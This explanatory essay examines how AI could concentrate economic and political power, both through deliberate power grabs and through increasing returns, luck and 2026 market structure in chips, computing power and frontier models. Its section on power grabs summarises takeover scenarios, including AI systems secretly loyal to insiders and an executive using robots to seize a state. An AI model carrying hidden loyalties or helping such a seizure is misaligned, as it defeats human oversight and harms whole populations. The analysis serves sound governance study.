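# Planned and Unplanned Concentration of Power Through AI

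## What do misuse, structural risk and power grab mean?

Power concentration means that a few actors hold a growing share of the ability to decide outcomes. These outcomes may be economic, political or military, or they may concern what people get to know. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects all of these because it can do work that would otherwise require many people, who could refuse, resign or talk to the press. Someone might deliberately use AI to seize power. Power might also accumulate with a few companies or states as each takes the next opportunity. This second process is called emergent concentration, meaning that it results from many actors' separate choices and none of them aims at it. The terms used to distinguish the two come mostly from research on AI risks, where they were first used to classify harms in general.

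### Misuse, accidents and the last step

In the 2010s, researchers who worried about harm from AI mostly divided it into accidents and misuse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from machine learning systems, for example when designers specify the wrong objective. In misuse, the system does what its user wants, but the user's aim is wrong. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay by Zwetsloot and Dafoe of the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, described this division as the prevailing one. Its examples of misuse included deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, video or audio) made for political disruption, and drones turned into mobile bombs. Its standard example of an accident was a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

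The labels "misuse" and "accident" each suggest a remedy. Governments and developers can address misuse by keeping dangerous tools away from bad people and punishing those who get hold of them anyway. Engineers can address accidents by building systems that they understand and that do not fail catastrophically in new conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not object to either remedy. They objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. They argued that the chain is often much longer and offers earlier places to intervene.

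Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as an example of harm involving neither misuse nor malfunction of a technology. On one prominent interpretation of the war's origins, Europe's railways contributed to both its outbreak and its scope. Armies mobilised by train on interlocking schedules, so governments had to decide quickly and mobilise everything or nothing. Under that pressure, governments that were uncertain and acting mainly in defence could still end up in a general war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example illustrates how such a harm could occur but doesn't prove that the war came about this way.

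The railways changed the "structure" of the situation, meaning the environment and incentives under which people make their decisions. The essay's other illustration is an avalanche. A particular event always sets one off, but it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep.

Someone who thinks in terms of misuse expects the danger to fall if the malicious person's motives or access change, and someone who thinks in terms of accidents expects it to fall if the engineer is more careful. The structural view assumes that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Structural risk is therefore usually defined as risk that arises from incentives and circumstances, so that changing one actor's behaviour would barely reduce it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't estimate how many situations fit the assumption. It needs to be checked case by case, by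 asking whether the same outcome would have followed with someone else in the actor's position (the replacement test).

Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention power concentration in half a sentence of their essay. Among the structural harms that AI might cause, they list monopolistic markets, which could follow if AI leads to increasing returns to scale and thereby favours big companies. With increasing returns, being larger makes further growth easier, so leads widen. A market can then end up with a single firm even if every firm sells honest products and obeys the law. Zwetsloot and Dafoe allow that some structural harms could also involve malice.

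The avalanche is an imperfect model for a monopoly, though, because an avalanche does the same damage whoever triggers it. If market conditions are going to produce one dominant AI company, restraining today's leader may only let the runner-up take its place, leaving power just as concentrated. The harm can still change, because what the dominant company does may depend a great deal on who runs it, what its charter allows and which government it answers to.

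### Structure as a perspective

Some people who took up the idea treated "structural" as a third category beside misuse and accident. A later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone and drawing on a talk by Zwetsloot, tried to correct this. It describes structure primarily as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, by looking for incentives that make actors, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to act in ways that lead to harm. The perspective has no fixed list of risks, and a risk identified this way may also be an accident or a misuse.

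The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already discussed, is an example of the overlap. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make their car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. The forum post classed the crash as partly an accident and partly a product of structure. One commenter thought "accident" was too kind, because the engineers must have seen that they were putting appearances ahead of safety, and the post's author mostly conceded the point. The author replied that when things go wrong, the cause can be bad intent, incompetence or incentives,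 and is often a mixture of all three.

Misuse can also result from a mix of malice and ordinary career incentives. For example, researchers publish a language model, or the technique for training one, because publishing builds their reputation, and propagandists then use it to mass-produce false stories.

If structure is a perspective, it makes no sense to ask what share of the risk from AI is structural, because one can examine any risk for structural causes. One can still ask how much those causes matter to a given risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* does acknowledge that some risks require neither bad intent nor incompetence, and lists more monopolistic markets as an example. It also allows writers to define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, as long as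 they say so and accept that the category will have vague edges.

A case of power concentration can be both misuse and structural, or neither, because "misuse" depends on what somebody intended and "structural" depends on what would have happened otherwise. Both labels may apply when a company's managers buy up scarce chips to deprive their rivals of them. The managers act deliberately, but under pressures that would push any rival's managers to try the same thing. Neither label may apply to a founder of very rare ability, who might build a dominant company without aiming at dominance, in a market where nobody else would have managed it. "Misuse or structural?" is therefore a badly formed question, although people will go on asking it because the two labels call for such different remedies.

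Safety researchers still use these categories. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind co-written by Dafoe, sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. In misalignment, an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend; in a mistake, the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm. Structural risks are harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, where changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented the harm. The categories are meant to group risks that call for similar countermeasures, and the paper describes them as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive".

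The second half of that caveat matters for power because the paper defines misuse as a user intentionally having the AI system cause harm against the developer's intent. Suppose the head of an AI company orders its systems to help him take over a government. No user is defying the developer, unless the man counts as a rogue user of his own company's product. The harm is not misalignment, because the systems obey him, and it is not a mistake if they know what they are doing, as they may. It is not structural either, since a change in one person's behaviour would have prevented it. In discussing misuse, Shah and colleagues do observe that automation may concentrate power in whoever controls the AI, because a bad actor then needs less help from other people. But their definition fits an outsider who steals or abuses the tool far better than it fits the owner. A wider definition covers both by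 treating misuse as harm from people deliberately using AI for wrongful ends, whether or not they built it.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses "misuse" in roughly this wider sense. His list of risks in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) includes misuse for seizing power, by a dictator or a rogue company that controls the AI. He puts another form of power concentration, the radical concentration of wealth, under a separate entry on economic disruption, where he assumes that the AI takes part peacefully in the economy and nobody attacks anyone.

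### Power grabs and extreme power concentration

A power grab is a deliberate attempt by a person or group to seize power they are not entitled to. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what such an attempt would look like with advanced AI. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group or even a single person uses AI to seize control of a state, an act the report calls "wholly illegitimate". Those most likely to attempt one are heads of state, military officials and the people who run the leading AI projects.

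The report starts from the fact that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Armed forces and ministries might replace those people with AI systems loyal to one leader, who would then need nobody's cooperation. Someone inside an AI company might give its systems a secret loyalty, which they could pass on to later generations until some were running military equipment. A few insiders might also keep the strongest AI capabilities in weapons design, hacking and political strategy for themselves. All three routes to power assume AI well beyond what existed when the report came out, and the first two also assume that governments or armies deploy it widely.

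A power grab requires intent, but the intent may come late. A plotter intends from the start to gain dominant power and chooses each step to that end. An opportunist has no such plan but takes chances to gain or keep power as they arise. Forethought expects that many potential coup leaders would be opportunists, who would act only if they found themselves in a position to succeed. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a company automates its own research, raises trillions of dollars and builds a vast base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive has the robots build an army of tiny drones and takes over the state. The takeover is plainly a power grab, but nothing in the scenario requires him to have wanted it while the company was growing, so those earlier years may have been ordinary business.

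Stead and Hobbs (2026), in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, instead define extreme power concentration by its result. It is a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire enough power to severely disempower a majority of people, in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. Power here means an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. The scenario doesn't have to involve illegitimacy or a moment of seizure, so a company could meet the definition without breaking any law.

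Several of Stead and Hobbs's examples involve no intent to disempower anyone, although their definition seems to require it. One component of the definition is "The actor needs to use the power to disempower a majority of persons." They add that power has to be exercised before it does harm, and they write of actors "weaponising" it. But in their examples, one country or laboratory may gain a lead gradually and find that the lead reinforces itself. A developer may sell its systems to everybody and still reach a hegemonic position "due to market structure". They also include large-scale displacement of labour income among the ways a majority might lose economic power, and employers can cause this by each cutting their own costs.

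The definition could mean that an actor uses power in order to disempower people, or that an actor uses power for everyday purposes, such as setting prices or deciding which customers get scarce computing capacity, and people are disempowered as a result. The first reading excludes almost all emergent concentration. The second fits the examples better and includes a company where nobody is plotting to disempower people, but it still excludes an actor who holds overwhelming power and has not yet used it.

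Definitions by outcome alone avoid this difficulty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes "power centralization" as the AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain groups, leading to unequal benefits, without reference to anyone's intentions. This definition is so wide that it includes a great deal that is unfair but not catastrophic. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to disaster, argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that one also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Neither explanation has to include a plan. Stead and Hobbs cover much of what is needed by requiring that the actor use the power and that the result become entrenched.

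Some AI industry leaders describe their own position as unplanned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that power in AI had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who came to lead the companies (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, Fortune). But a chief executive has reasons to attribute his position to luck, and many deliberate decisions can contribute to a result that nobody planned.

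Suppose a company gains more power than any has so far, without breaking the law or planning to dominate. Customers choose its AI systems because they are the best on sale, and investors who see the growth supply capital cheaply. The managers spend it on more chips and better systems, which bring in more customers. After some years, the ministry that regulates the company, the newspapers that report on it and the firms that might have displaced it all run on its systems, and the directors find that nobody is in a position to check them. Nobody has misused AI or seized power. If the directors now decide to keep their power, does that decision make it a power grab?

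## How can power concentrate when nobody plans it?

In markets with increasing returns, the ordinary decisions of customers, investors and managers can together make one company dominant. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list power concentration among the "systemic" risks, which they describe as threats "no single actor intended".

In the economy that Alfred Marshall described in the late nineteenth century, companies usually ran into limits as they grew. A coffee plantation that kept expanding eventually had to plant on worse land, so its costs rose and its competitors kept their share of the market. In *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1996) contrasts these diminishing returns with the technology industries, where he argues that leads tend to widen. Several separate mechanisms determine which pattern AI companies follow.

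### How growth can feed on itself

Developing a leading AI system is expensive, but serving one more customer with it is cheap. As a company gains customers, its development cost per customer falls, so it can undercut a smaller rival or charge the same price and make more profit on each sale. Arthur's figures for Microsoft Windows are $50 million for the first disk and $3 for each one after it. At a million copies the average cost is $53, and at a hundred million it is $3.50. A rival with equally good engineers and a hundredth of the sales would lose money if it matched the larger firm's price. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could.

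This advantage fades once a company has so many customers that the fixed cost per customer hardly matters. Going from a hundred million copies of Windows to two hundred million saves only another 25 cents a copy, so a market of that size has room for several producers. AI also differs from software on a disk because every answer uses computing power, so the cost of serving customers may eventually exceed the cost of development. However, Forethought expects that rapidly rising development costs could leave even fewer organisations at the frontier. If those costs rise as fast as the market grows, the fixed cost per customer will continue to matter.

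Network effects make a product more useful to each user as others join. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, give the example of two instant messaging services that don't work well together. Newcomers can reach more people on the larger service, and each one who joins it makes it larger still. Among n users there are n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, so a service with ten times as many users has about a hundred times as many pairs who can talk to each other. If users can message each other across the two services, most of the larger one's advantage disappears.

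An AI assistant can answer a question just as well if the user's friends don't have accounts, so its network effects are probably more indirect. Software firms build tools for the assistant with the most users, and those tools attract more users. According to Arthur, the operating system DOS came to dominate personal computing this way in the 1980s, even though computer professionals derided it.

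A network effect may concentrate use without concentrating power. Power depends on whether one firm owns the standard that everybody needs to share. The entry on *path dependence* at the economic history site EH.net gives the example of railway gauges, which are worth more to a railway when more connecting lines use them. Many railways can share one gauge and remain independent. IBM let other firms build machines compatible with its personal computer, and the design took over the market, but in Arthur's account IBM ended up with a small share of the gains. Microsoft, which owned DOS, did far better.

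Customers may also improve a product by using it. A company can train the next version of its AI system on records of where the current one fails, which brings in more customers and more records. Each further record usually adds less than the one before. In ordinary statistical estimation, for example, it takes four times as much data to halve the error and sixteen times as much to quarter it. The feedback stops when customers no longer notice the difference, or when privacy law or a contract prevents the company from using the records. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that the people who produce information, including chatbot users, negotiate over it as a group. That would make the records more expensive for whoever collects the most.

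Revenue pays for further growth too, but reinvestment alone doesn't widen a lead. If two companies have revenues of $150 billion and $100 billion and each spends half on expansion, they grow at the same rate, and the larger stays 1.5 times the size of the smaller. But if each must first spend $50 billion on developing a competitive model, that cost takes a third of the larger company's revenue and half of the smaller's, so the larger can grow faster. Cheaper borrowing for large firms would have a similar effect. Growth doesn't always depend on revenue, however, because investors can give a promising small company much more money than it earns.

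The last mechanism is more specific to AI. Companies use their AI systems to write code and run experiments, and better systems can do more of the work of building their successors. Forethought argues that once AI surpasses human experts at AI research, the leading project could improve its algorithms much faster than its rivals and gain a huge advantage. But every laboratory with good AI can speed up its research, so the lead will widen only if the leader's research speeds up by a larger proportion than everyone else's. That may not happen if new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, or if experiments have to wait for computing power no matter how many AI systems are available to design them.

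### Arthur's urns

Arthur suggested representing markets like these with an urn model, a device from probability theory. The urn contains balls of several colours, with a colour for each firm and a ball for each customer. Customers arrive one at a time and stay with the firm they choose. A new customer joins firm i with probability

x_i^g / (x_1^g + x_2^g + … + x_n^g)

where x_i is the number of customers that firm i already has, n is the number of firms, and the power g measures how strongly size attracts custom. Suppose there are two firms, with 60% and 40% of the market. If g is 0.5, the next customer joins the larger firm with a probability of about 55%. If g is 1, the probability is 60%, and if g is 2, it is about 69%.

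When g is below 1, the leader wins more than half of the new customers, but a smaller share of them than it already has of the market, so its market share falls. Firms that are otherwise alike end up with equal shares, however unequal they were at the start.

With g equal to 1, the leader wins new customers in proportion to its share, so on average its share stays the same. Chance can still move the share, mostly early on, when one customer is a large part of the market. If two identical firms begin with one customer each, every final split is equally likely, so there is a one in five chance that one of them finishes with more than 90% of the market.

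When g is above 1, one firm ends up with nearly all the customers. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) explain in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* that the losing firms win only a limited number of further customers, however long the process continues. If g is 2 and two firms start with one customer each, there is about a 54% chance that one of them wins every customer from then on.

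Drinea and colleagues use a simple approximation to estimate how much the losing firm grows. If y is the size of the larger firm and x the size of the smaller, their expected gains are in the ratio dy/dx = (y/x)^g. If the firms start with 200 and 100 customers and g is 2, the solution is 1/y = 1/x − 1/200. As y grows without limit, x approaches 200, so the smaller firm only doubles. Exact calculations agree closely, giving the smaller firm an average of 201 customers once there are a million in total.

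Monopoly may take a long time to arrive. In another of their calculations, g is 1.1, the two firms start with one customer each, and the market grows to a million. Even at that size, the chance that either firm has more than 80% of the customers is below 80%. Weak feedback might therefore have little effect before a new technology replaces the old one. Arthur says that a firm's hold on a market lasts only as long as the wave of technology it belongs to. The value of g is also hard to determine. Gottfried and Grosskinsky describe such feedback functions as hypothetical constructions that can barely be measured in real systems, so the urn model can't be used to forecast the AI industry.

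*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) considers a market where customers, unlike those in the urn, have their own tastes. Half prefer technology A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and both technologies improve as more people adopt them. At first, each customer chooses the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. If A gets far enough ahead, it improves so much that even customers who prefer B choose it, and everyone chooses A from then on.

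Suppose B's natural customers switch once A is 20 adoptions ahead, and A's natural customers switch once B is 30 ahead. By the usual formula for coin-toss gambling, A wins with probability 30/(20 + 30), or 60%. Someone who knew every customer's preferences could work out these odds but not the winner. A small subsidy for the loser wouldn't help after the market had tipped, because the gap in quality would keep growing. However, if the improvements run out and the two technologies level off at different qualities, both can survive among the customers who prefer them.

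No firm in either model has a strategy, so dominance doesn't require a plan. In Arthur's 1983 model, the technologies are open to everybody and nobody sets a price, so nobody can buy a rival, mislead a customer or sell at a loss to gain market share.

Increasing returns can produce a monopoly without a plan, but that doesn't mean any actual monopoly arose that way. In a 1996 article, Arthur advises managers on how to use increasing returns to capture a market. Netscape, for example, gave away its browser and won 70% of the market, and Microsoft used cheap upgrades to move its DOS users to Windows. Managers who understand increasing returns can try to push their firm past the tipping point, and afterwards the market may look the same as if the firm had been lucky.

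### Inequality from luck alone

Firms can become very unequal in size even if being large gives them no advantage. Around 1930, the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. Under Gibrat's law, each firm's size changes each period by a random percentage drawn from the same distribution for all firms, so a large company is as likely to grow by 10% as a corner shop is.

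Richiardi (2004), in *Generalizing Gibrat*, simulated 1,000 identical firms whose growth averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 15% per period. The average size of a firm stayed about the same, but most firms shrank towards nothing and a few became extremely large, because gains and losses multiply. A firm that grows by 15% and then shrinks by 15% ends up at about 98% of its original size (1.15 × 0.85). After a hundred periods, the typical firm in such a simulation is less than a third of its starting size, while one firm in a hundred has grown more than tenfold.

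The urn model with g equal to 1 also has proportional growth, but its market shares settle down because chance acts through one customer at a time, and each customer matters less as the market grows. In Gibrat's model, a shock such as a failed product or a lost lawsuit affects the whole firm at once, so it matters as much to a large firm, relative to its size, as to a small one. Inequality within a fixed group of firms therefore keeps increasing.

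Real firms only roughly follow Gibrat's law. *Scaling behavior in economics* cites considerable evidence that larger firms' growth fluctuates less, perhaps because they are more diversified. Earlier studies had supported the law, but *Size and The Growth of Firms* (1965) found that large firms had grown significantly faster than small ones over the previous decade. By contrast, *Do Pareto-Zipf and Gibrat laws hold true?* describes a general view that among small and medium-sized firms, growth slows as firms get bigger.

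Theories of random growth also imply particular patterns in the market shares of an industry's largest firms. Kwoka (1978), in *The Diversity of Firm Size Distributions in Manufacturing Industries*, tested one such pattern in 314 American industries and found that only 38% fitted it. The largest firm's share averaged 17.5% but ranged from 1% to 69%, and leaders with similar market shares had very different runners-up. These results suggest that luck leaves a good deal unexplained. McCloughan (1995), in *Simulation of Concentration Development from Modified Gibrat Growth-Entry-Exit Processes*, simulated 280 industries using realistic figures and found that systematic differences in firms' growth shaped concentration more than the entry and exit of firms did.

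Gibrat's law is still useful as a baseline. A very large firm among many small ones isn't enough to show that the large firm was better run, that the market favoured size or that anybody schemed.

### Two laboratories

Computing power is convenient to compare because AI laboratories need it both to develop systems and to run them. Suppose one laboratory has 1.5 times as much as another, or 60% of their combined total. If both laboratories' computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, after five years each will have nearly 98 times as much as it started with, and the leader will still have 60% of the total.

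If the follower's computing power instead only doubles each year, the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's grows by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, every year. The leader's share of the total rises to 65% after one year, 70% after two and about 82% after five, when the leader has more than four and a half times the follower's computing power.

The follower might be growing more slowly because its managers are worse. In that case better managers could restore its growth, and the leader's size has nothing to do with the widening gap. Or the follower might be growing more slowly because it is smaller, for example because development costs take up more of its income. Better managers would not remove that handicap, which gets worse as the difference in size grows. A lead compounds, or adds to itself, only where being larger makes a firm grow faster. The same is true in the urn model,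 where a firm's expected growth relative to its size is proportional to x^(g−1), which rises with size only if g is above 1.

The lead can still be harmful when both laboratories grow at the same rate. If they start with 1.5 units and 1 unit of computing power and both grow 2.5-fold a year, the gap between them widens from half a unit to about 49 units in five years. Each laboratory's share of their combined computing power stays constant, and that share is the better measure when they compete for the same customers. The growing gap could matter more in a contest that depends on absolute numbers, such as how many more AI systems one side can set to work on a problem.

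### What pushes the other way

Imitation lets a follower grow faster than its own research would allow. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a competitor that knows something is possible can skip the failed attempts. The follower may then stay a fixed amount of time behind the leader. Suppose the leader's capability, on some measure, grows 2.5-fold a year and rivals need six months to copy each advance. The leader stays ahead by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. If AI-assisted research speeds the leader up to 10-fold a year and copying still takes six months, that factor doubles to about 3.2. To keep the lead from growing, imitation has to speed up along with research.

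A more direct way of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower gets some of the results of the leader's research for much less than the leader spent. Vincent and colleagues note the irony that AI laboratories train on scraped and sometimes pirated content, and other laboratories then try to train on the leading models' outputs. The leader can resist by limiting access or keeping its best system for internal use. Distillation also does little to help a follower take the lead, because it requires a stronger model to copy.

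Vincent and colleagues nevertheless expect AI to concentrate power, and their reasoning also starts from the low cost of copying. Competition drives the price of anything that people can copy freely towards zero, so writers and researchers earn little from what they produce, while companies large enough to gather and exploit it profit. Vincent and colleagues see no natural limit to this concentration. Their argument is theoretical, and it is weaker for AI models than for articles or music. If rivals can copy a model as easily as they copy its training data, the model can't support a monopoly for long. A lasting advantage would then have to come from things that are harder to copy, such as chips, capital and established customers.

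The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Open-weight models give trailing developers a free starting point. They also limit what the leading developer can charge for anything of similar quality, which leaves it less money to reinvest. Vincent and colleagues doubt that openness is enough to spread power, because the best closed models may keep or extend their lead and people may need a lot of capital to profit from open ones. If profiting from open models does take a lot of capital, power could move from the companies that develop models to the companies that own data centres.

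Falling prices can also disperse power or concentrate it. When a given level of capability becomes cheaper to produce, more firms can afford to offer it, and a company's lead from last year loses its value. But the cost of entry at the frontier may be rising at the same time. Low prices are harder on firms that have few customers to spread their fixed costs over, and a leader can deliberately cut prices to gain users, as Netscape did. Cheaper AI disperses power if it lets followers grow proportionally faster than the leader, but if it only lowers what customers pay, the leader's share may not change.

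Whether a leading laboratory pulls further ahead depends on how steeply returns to research diminish. Suppose that a laboratory's rate of progress is proportional to its capability raised to the power g, so that g combines the help it gets from better AI with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. One laboratory starts with a capability of 1.5 and another with 1. If g is 0.5, then by the time the follower has improved a hundredfold, the leader is only about 4.5% ahead. If g is 1.5, then by the time the follower has quadrupled, the leader is 2.5 times as capable. AI speeds up research in both cases, but the lead widens only if the help each improvement gives to the next more than offsets the increasing difficulty.

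Customers who use several suppliers weaken the feedback. In the urn, each customer picks one firm and stays, and size strongly influences the choice. Suppose instead that g is 2 and a fraction m of customers always split their business equally between two firms. For m up to one half, the leader's long-run share is (1 + √(1 − 2m))/2. If a fifth of customers split their business, the leader's share settles at about 89% instead of approaching 100%. If two fifths do so, its share is about 72%, and if half or more do, the firms end up equal. A minority of careful buyers can thus keep a rival in business even when the market stays far from balanced. But buyers must be free to split their orders, and a dominant supplier may discourage this with exclusive contracts or volume discounts.

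## Do today's AI market figures show drift or design?

The AI industry is a chain of suppliers. Nvidia and a few other companies design AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power. Laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic use that power to develop and run their models. Some stages of the chain are far more concentrated than others, and the market shares depend a good deal on what one counts.

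### Chips and chip factories

Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts its share of computing power lower, at a little over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest. Nvidia therefore outsells everyone else combined by about 4.9 to 1 in dollars (83/17), but only by about 1.5 to 1 in computing power (60/40). That would mean its customers pay roughly three times as much per unit of computing power, but the comparison is loose because the two shares cover different periods.

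Part of that premium may come from the accounting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimates, counts Nvidia chips at the price customers pay, which includes Nvidia's profit, but counts Google's own chips, called TPUs, at the price Google pays its suppliers, which includes no profit for Google. If the 83% rests on similar accounting, it overstates Nvidia's lead. Any remaining premium could come from market power, or from chips and software that are worth the extra money.

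Nvidia's competitors are growing too. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. In China, Nvidia has fallen below 60% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Customers' preferences explain only part of that decline, because Washington restricted Nvidia's exports and Beijing pressed data centres to buy domestic chips.

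Competition between chip designers does little to disperse manufacturing. According to Stead and Hobbs, TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and its customers include Nvidia, Google and AMD. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's still depends on TSMC. Morgan (2026) reported in *AI Chips Drive Around A Third Of TSMC Revenues* that AI chips brought in about a third of TSMC's revenue by mid-2026. In November TSMC's board approved another $40.9 billion for factories, packaging and research, which gives some idea of what a challenger would have to spend.

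### Who owns the computing power

Stead and Hobbs also write that three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, gave a similar figure in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025). Epoch AI's estimates don't support that figure. They put the combined share of five companies, those three plus Meta and Oracle, at 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

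A news report reposted on longform.social gives Epoch AI's estimates for most of the five. Microsoft has the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100s, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. Epoch AI says Google has the most, largely because of its TPUs. But Google would need about 44 million, more than twelve times Microsoft's holding, for the top three cloud companies to own two-thirds of the world total. If Google has around 5 million, the three own about 55%. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* gives a similar estimate from Synergy Research, that the three have 58% of capacity in the world's very large data centres, including those that do no AI work.

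The increase from 63% to 71% is still substantial. The ratio of the five companies' computing power to everyone else's grew by about 23% a year, close to the rate in the earlier example of two laboratories. Some of this growth may reflect how Epoch AI selected the companies. It chose the five that were largest at the end of the period, which would exclude any company that had fallen behind.

These shares could change quickly, because most of the world's AI chips are new. The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that rate, chips sold in the last twelve months make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Different buyers could become the largest owners within a couple of years if they could get the money and the chips.

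Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented computing power as the cloud company's, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. These cloud companies could hold considerable power over the laboratories, but a laboratory that rents from two or three of them can bargain with each. Some of these arrangements are between competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a giant data centre that belongs to SpaceXAI. The record for the largest AI data centre has passed between several companies since 2024.

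Concentration by country is more pronounced. About 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the total, less than any one of the top American owners. The ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips, so the Chinese share is probably somewhat higher.

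Capital spending suggests that the largest owners mean to stay ahead. In August, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) reported that big technology companies had committed nearly $2 trillion to AI hardware and memory, including $811 billion from Google and only $57 billion from Apple. These commitments cover future purchases, so they aren't directly comparable to a year's spending. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that, from the third quarter of 2026, the five largest owners would together spend more on investment than their businesses brought in. They would then have to draw on savings or outside money to keep building at the same pace.

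### The models themselves

The market for frontier models, the most capable ones available, is less settled. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 169 points until 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. About a week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's next model had roughly tied it. Because the two laboratories keep overtaking each other, neither has a monopoly, though together they may be a duopoly.

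The best open-weight models trail the leading models by some months. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which one of them, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It used security fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received. The same approach failed on Chrome. Until recently, abilities like this required special access to a frontier model or a great deal of expertise, so in this field at least, the abilities and their dangers have spread beyond the leading laboratories.

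Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. An older Epoch AI summary gave a range of 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. At the 13-fold rate, a rival that matches the leader's score six months later can do so for about 28% of the leader's original cost per answer. Over roughly the same years, the five biggest owners of computing power increased their share of it. Existing capabilities can therefore become cheap and widely available while the computing power used to develop new ones becomes more concentrated.

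All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If a laboratory has a much better model in-house, its real lead is larger than the index shows.

### Necessity and choice

Increasing returns or luck can produce the same market shares as a plan, so commentators tend to read the figures according to what they already believe about big companies. *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, from the free-market think tank AEI, treats today's market structure as a by-product of earlier innovation. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, from the AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, argues that cloud companies have arranged to profit whichever AI product succeeds. Particular decisions are better evidence of intent, especially those that cost and scale did not force on a company.

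Buying chips years ahead is weak evidence of a plan to concentrate power. According to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026), demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, and a manager who expects a shortage would order early even if the company had no rivals. Suspicion would be more reasonable if a company left chips idle while refusing to rent them out, or paid prices that made sense only if competitors went without. The totals in Shilov's report don't show whether any company has done either.

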